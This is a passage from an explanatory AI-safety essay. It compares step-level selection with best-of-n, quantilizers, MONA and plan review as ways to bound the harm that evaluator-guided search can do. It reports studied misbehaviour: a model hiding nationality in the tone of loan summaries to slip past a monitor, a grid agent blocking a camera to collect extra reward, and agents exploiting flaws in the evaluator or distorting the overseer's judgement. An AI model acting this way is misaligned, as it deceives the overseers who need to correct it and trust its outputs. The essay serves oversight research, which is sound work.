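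The base models may have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. Programming tests, where lucky guesses are very unlikely, showed the same pattern.

They have less evidence about the solutions themselves. They compared probabilities on only two problems to show that the base model could have written what the trained model wrote. Also, when a base model solves a problem in one of its 128 attempts, its solution may differ from the trained model's.

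Karan and Du's results partly support Yue and colleagues, since sampling from the base model, with no further training, came close to matching reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* also describes training as steering the model towards reasoning that the base model could already reach, but its evidence concerns single tokens. If the base model made each of the 38 changed choices one time in three, it would make all 38 only about once in 10^18 attempts. So the base model might almost never produce the trained model's exact solution, even though each token was among its top three. Yue and colleagues' test cannot detect this, because it counts any correct solution.

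Whether a model "could already write" a solution also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. If 256 attempts by the base model can match what training achieved, training moved the model by only about ln 256, or 5.5 nats. Solving the earlier 20-step problem took about 32 nats. On this evidence, the reinforcement learning they studied did not come near the large gains that step-level selection could produce in theory.

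*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training with a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. AlphaProof's progress also suggests that the limit is not fixed, since later versions solved problems that earlier ones could not solve even with much more search. AlphaProof was trained very extensively, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training could surpass the base model.

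Repeated training could explain how both findings can be true. Suppose one round lets the model routinely find a kind of solution that it used to find once in 256 attempts. If the next round achieves the same improvement, the model could routinely find solutions that the base model would have found once in about 65,000 attempts. After enough rounds, it could solve problems that the base model would practically never solve. But by then the model would have been shaped by its own successes, so researchers would have to compare each step it proposed with the base model's predictions to know whether the step was still human-like.

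## What human-like steps guarantee about the whole

Suppose researchers made that comparison for some system and found that all its steps were human-like. The proposer would have given every step a reasonable probability, but the evaluator would still have chosen which steps the system took. Whether the whole is safe would then depend on how much selection can increase the probability of a harmful outcome.

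### One choice and many choices

Best-of-n can make an outcome at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt, because n attempts are at most n times as likely as one to include it. This limit holds even if the evaluator is malicious and picks a letter that threatens the landlord whenever one is among the attempts.

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each output when no two outputs have the same score. Suppose an ordinary sample scores no higher than output y with probability F, and strictly lower with probability G. The best of n samples is then y with probability F^n − G^n. Since F − G is the original probability of y, selection multiplies that probability by

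F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)G + … + G^(n−1).

The sum has n terms, none greater than 1, so it cannot exceed n. It comes close to n only for outputs near the top of the ranking. With ten candidates, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times less likely. A threatening letter therefore becomes more likely only if the evaluator scores it highly.

In step-level selection, the same limit applies to each choice. Selecting among n candidates can multiply the probability of a step by at most n, so over T steps it can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to n^T. With ten candidates per step and 20 steps, the limit is 10^20, compared with 10 for a single choice among ten complete solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that doubling the probability of each step can make a sequence 2^T times as likely, or about a million times as likely over 20 steps.

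If the proposer would produce a harmful sequence one time in a billion, a single choice among ten complete solutions raises its probability to at most one in 100 million. For step-level selection, the upper bound is 10^11, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. This bound is informative only for outcomes with an original probability below n^−T, or 10^−20 in this case. A sequence never falls below that level if each of its steps has a probability of at least 1/n. So a screen that admits only steps with a probability of 10% or more gives no guarantee about the whole when the evaluator chooses among ten candidates at each step.

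The true risk can still be well below the bound. Suppose the harmful sequence has 20 steps, the proposer generates each with 10% probability, and the evaluator always prefers them. With 10 candidates per step, the next harmful step is among them 65% of the time, so the system completes the sequence about once in 5,300 attempts. With 50 candidates per step, it completes the sequence 90% of the time. The proposer alone would complete it once in 10^20 attempts.

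Selection raises the risk of harm much less when the harm needs only a few unusual steps than when it needs many. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing something reckless at each of 20 steps, regardless of what happened before. If one reckless step is enough to cause a disaster, choosing among ten candidates at each step raises the risk from about 2% to at most 20%. If a disaster takes three reckless steps, selection can raise the risk from about one in a million to one in a thousand. With n candidates per step, harm that requires k unusual steps can become roughly n^k times as likely. But it is a strong assumption that earlier steps don't affect the chance of recklessness, because a few reckless choices may lead the proposer to imitate a more reckless person.

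These limits apply equally to good outcomes. In the 40-step problem from the start of the argument, the right solution had a probability of 10^−40, so a system that reliably solves the problem must make that solution about 10^40 times as likely. If a limit allows this increase and ignores what the evaluator prefers, it also allows harmful outcomes that were just as improbable.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a type of agent, the "quantilizer," around this kind of limit. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of some distribution, such as the actions a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

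Each action in the top 10% becomes ten times as likely, and the rest become impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the original distribution, whatever harm the actions might do. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. The guarantee holds even if the designers left something important out of the utility function. One of MIRI's examples is a system that reduces cancer by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. If people would almost never do this, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, however highly its utility function ranks the plan.

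A 0.1-quantilizer has the same worst-case limit on harm as best-of-ten, but its choices rank higher on average, at the 95th percentile rather than about the 91st. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit can achieve higher expected utility.

The guarantee covers a single choice, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a trading program might pick at random each day from the top tenth of the trades a person might make. If people make a certain reckless trade 10% of the time, and the program's profit estimates rank exactly those trades highest, the program will make a reckless trade every day. When each reckless trade does its own separate damage, the expected total is at most ten times what a person would cause. But if the market crashes only after 20 reckless days in a row, a person would cause the crash with probability 10^−20 and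 the program would cause it with certainty. The program is then 10^20 times as likely to cause the crash, which is exactly the n^T bound.

The program could instead quantilize once, over complete 20-day plans. This would restore the factor of ten but lose most of the benefit. In the earlier 20-step problem, a random choice from the top tenth of complete attempts would almost always be wrong.

Kosoy looks for a middle way in the post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes, the standard model of repeated choice, in which the effect of an action depends only on the current state. The unknown harm becomes a penalty attached to states and actions, and the system chooses a whole policy that takes this penalty into account. Kosoy's algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However,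 if harm depends on how earlier steps combine, the state has to record those steps, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The method therefore suits tasks with compact states better than it suits writing letters or research plans.

### Steps that only look good

Even a well-meaning evaluator can favour harmful steps, since a step may score highly either because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it. The more candidates the system draws, the more likely it is that the winner was overrated.

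Suppose a letter has 20 sentences, one sentence in 100 cites a housing law that does not exist, and the evaluator always picks the letter or sentence with more of these false citations. The table shows the average number of false citations in the final letter.

| Candidates | Choosing among complete letters | Choosing each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 12.7 |

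Even the worst of 100 complete letters is unlikely to contain more than two or three false citations, because a letter with more would need several unlikely sentences at once. Step-level selection collects such sentences one at a time, which is also how it efficiently assembles 20 good steps.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that early steps can also make the evaluator less reliable later. For example, if the letter introduces the tenant as a retired surveyor, the evaluator may trust its technical claims more, even though neither the introduction nor the claims would look unusual alone.

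Christiano raises a more extreme concern on Arbital, that an agent optimising for human approval might find actions that distort a person's judgement just by being seen. Some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. Human-like proposals offer some protection, because a proposer trained on people's letters would rarely write text that does this. They offer much less protection against flattery and false confidence, which are common in what people write.

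The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how ordinary sentences can carry a hidden message. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries, but with ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to describe the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. It called a Welsh teacher's ratio of debt to income very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had hardly any income left over. The monitor penalised almost nothing, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

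A loan officer might have written either summary. The code was the relation between nationality and tone, which can't be seen in any single summary. This model learned the code through training, but a fixed decision-maker also responded to the tone of summaries. An evaluator that scored summaries by the decisions they led to could therefore select for the same code, even if the proposer never changed.

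Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of relying more heavily on an imperfect evaluator. They compared beam search with independent sampling on school and competition mathematics, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. The evaluator kept one in eight partial solutions at each step. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right.

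When each method produced one solution, search solved more problems than independent sampling. On the competition problems, however, search guided by a value model fell behind once each method produced four solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 20 percentage points. In 77% to 89% of this search's failures, depending on the test, the evaluator at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Giving the evaluator more candidates at the first step helped little and sometimes made its choice worse.

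The problem was most serious on the hardest competition problems, where search should have been most useful. Value-guided search trailed by 24 points there at 32 solutions. When Yu and colleagues trained the models only on easier problems, the gap on the hardest ones grew to 33 points. Some of the gap probably arose because solutions from one beam tend to resemble each other. The proposers also had no incentive to mislead the evaluator, so these errors did not come from deception. But a system meant to exceed people will spend much of its time on hard and unfamiliar problems, where such errors are most common.

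### Whether the overseer must withstand search anyway

These results suggest limiting the search so that it finds fewer of the evaluator's weaknesses. Christiano thinks a limit on KL divergence or his own scheme of meeting halfway might help, though both seem tricky to him. He mainly replies that developers need an overseer who can withstand search in any case. Searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good way to solve problems, so a system that could not do it safely would lose out to systems that did it anyway. His preferred method, amplification, also contains search, because the people within it look for good options.

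Christiano hopes to make overseers harder to fool by combining many limited judgements into a more reliable one, an approach he calls security amplification. He acknowledges that this would remove only weaknesses that came from the human, leaving any that the learning process introduced.

An overseer who runs a search for a particular purpose can decide how many candidates to test and which kinds to avoid, whereas a training process applies the same pressure everywhere, under rules its designers set in advance. An overseer might therefore withstand the first kind of search but fail under the second. Christiano's reply is strongest for developers who must match the performance of unrestricted systems. A modest search may be enough for a tenant's letter, and the evaluator then needs to withstand only that search.

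### Approval at every step

Unlike best-of-n, step-level selection also lets the overseer intervene before the plan is complete. A lawyer who sees a letter sentence by sentence can ask why it mentions the landlord's children and refuse the sentence if there is no good answer. Similarly, an overseer can refuse an agent's action before it has any effect. Refusing every step that lacks a clear purpose would make it hard for a system to prepare a harmful plan through a series of odd but harmless-looking actions.

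MONA, which rewards each action for its immediate result and the overseer's forecast, builds on this idea. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single undesired actions that earn a high reward from multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the reward. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control the states or rewards after its current step, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives for the current step.

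Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment used a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into the hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after the first. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to put one block in front of the camera, push in the other, and then push in the first. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate forecasts from the overseer, pushed in only one block, as intended. When the forecasts were less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well. But even with very inaccurate forecasts, there were some planning distances at which it performed well without cheating.

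The same distinction applies when a system selects steps instead of learning them. If the evaluator scores each candidate by the overseer's forecast, selection resembles MONA. If a tree search scores a step by the final results it can reach, the system can choose a step purely for what that step sets up, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. This is how a search finds the rook sacrifice in chess and how an agent finds the camera trick in the grid. Much of the strength of tree search therefore comes from the kind of planning that MONA removes.

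Which forecast is best also depends on whether the aim is strength or safety. A value function selects steps best when it predicts how the system itself will continue. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The researchers consider this rule too restrictive in most cases, because people can judge plans they could not carry out. They generally prefer an overseer who assumes the agent will continue, but who never observes what it does next.

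An overseer could also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, which would make more strategies acceptable. But in the loan experiment, traders in such a market might notice the hidden code and correctly predict that the summary would lead to a high score. The overseer would then reward the code without knowing it was there. Asking the agent to explain each step has a similar weakness, because the agent may learn to write persuasive explanations.

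### What MONA gives up

MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the trained agent performs at least as well as the expert. This is an instance of the policy improvement theorem, and they describe the result as one step of improvement, compared with none for imitation. An agent with one step of improvement can still miss a forced checkmate, as in the earlier chess example. MONA would play optimally if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, but the overseer would already have to know the value of every move.

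In the loan experiment, giving up reward was the right thing to do. MONA reached roughly the highest score possible without using nationality, and ordinary training exceeded it by cheating. In the case of Move 37, MONA would have given up something valuable, because it cannot distinguish a brilliant surprise from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's ability to find novel solutions and the strength of our evidence that its actions are beneficial. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could probably detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

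MONA also offers no absolute guarantee. A step that earns approval for good reasons may happen to set up a later trick, and the agent may then find the trick without having planned it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation. That seems right for tricks that need long and precise preparation, but it is less reassuring for tricks that need only a few steps.

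### Ideas the overseer does not understand

Inspecting a step helps only if the overseer understands it. Byrnes doubts approval on the grounds that nobody can rate a plan built on ideas people do not yet have, and this doubt therefore applies to stepwise inspection too.

If a person might have taken each step, a person could presumably understand it, but doing so may require understanding everything before it, because the step is human-like only in that context. A mathematician could follow almost any single line of a long proof after studying the preceding 300 pages, but someone who sees only the line can check little beyond its grammar. As the system's work departs from what people know, the overseer has to either learn a new subject to keep up or approve steps because they resemble earlier ones that worked.

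An overseer who rejects unfamiliar ideas will limit the system to roughly what humans already know, while one who approves them on trust is no longer checking the system's work. This objection is weaker for formal proofs, because a proof checker verifies each line even if no one understands it. It is strongest for long-term strategy and basic research.

Byrnes regards human supervision of much more capable systems as a dead end, but still sees some value in approval. People who take pride in their honesty often reject a plan to deceive someone as soon as they think of it, because they imagine how a person they admire would react, even though that person may know nothing about their work. Similarly, an evaluator might recognise that a step is dishonest without being able to judge the science behind it. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build this into an AI system, and it would not help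 with a step that is honest but dangerous for reasons nobody understands.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers could reduce the risk by using larger steps, drawing fewer candidates, limiting the total effect of selection, or reviewing the whole plan before the system acts. The table applies each remedy to the 20-step problem, starting with ten candidates per step and an evaluator that always recognises the right step. Without selection, the proposer solves the problem once in 95 trillion attempts.

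| Remedy | Most that selection can multiply an outcome's probability | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^20 | 10% |
| Larger steps: four choices instead of 20 | 10,000 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Fewer candidates: two instead of ten | about 1 million | about 1 in 750 million |
| A total limit of 1,000 | 1,000 | at most about 1 in 95 billion |
| Review of the whole plan | 10^20 before the review | up to 10% |

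Larger steps mean fewer choices, but the proposer then has to get five small steps right in a row before the evaluator can help. Larger steps are also harder to inspect, since a harmful trick may fit inside a single one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for designers to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous in one step. Careful oversight may therefore require more steps, which would raise the n^T bound. Nobody knows how small a safe step would have to be for very capable systems.

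Drawing fewer candidates keeps the steps easy to inspect and saves computation. But it misses most of the rare good steps, because a system that draws only two candidates will seldom include a step that people take one time in 20. Its protection also weakens as tasks get longer, since with two candidates per step the bound passes a trillion after 40 steps.

A limit on total divergence lets the system concentrate its selection where it matters most, perhaps on a few difficult steps, and follow the proposer elsewhere. But KL divergence is an average, so limiting it can still allow one outcome to become far more likely. A limit of 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000, would allow a one-in-a-billion outcome to happen about 36% of the time. A rule that no outcome may become more than 1,000 times as likely would hold it to one in a million. Farquhar and colleagues add that distance from the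 original behaviour has no direct connection to danger or to how hard an action is to supervise. They also see no easy way to choose how strict the limit should be, particularly when the overseer cannot detect the behaviour the limit is meant to prevent. Quantilizers have a similar problem, since someone must choose both the fraction and the distribution.

Reviewing the whole plan preserves the most capability. A reviewer can notice a pattern that no single step reveals, such as harsher summaries for English applicants across many loan files. But the system has to complete the plan before carrying out any of it, which is possible for a letter or a computer program but difficult when each action depends on how the world responds. The reviewer also needs to look for harm, not just strangeness, because a superhuman plan will look strange compared with human work.

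Selection can also exploit the reviewer, which is another evaluator. If the system submits new plans until one passes, the review becomes another round of best-of-n, and harmful plans get through when the reviewer misjudges them. Training on the verdicts would be worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A review therefore protects best when the system gets few attempts and its developers don't train on the verdicts, though they then lose a good source of information about how to improve the system.
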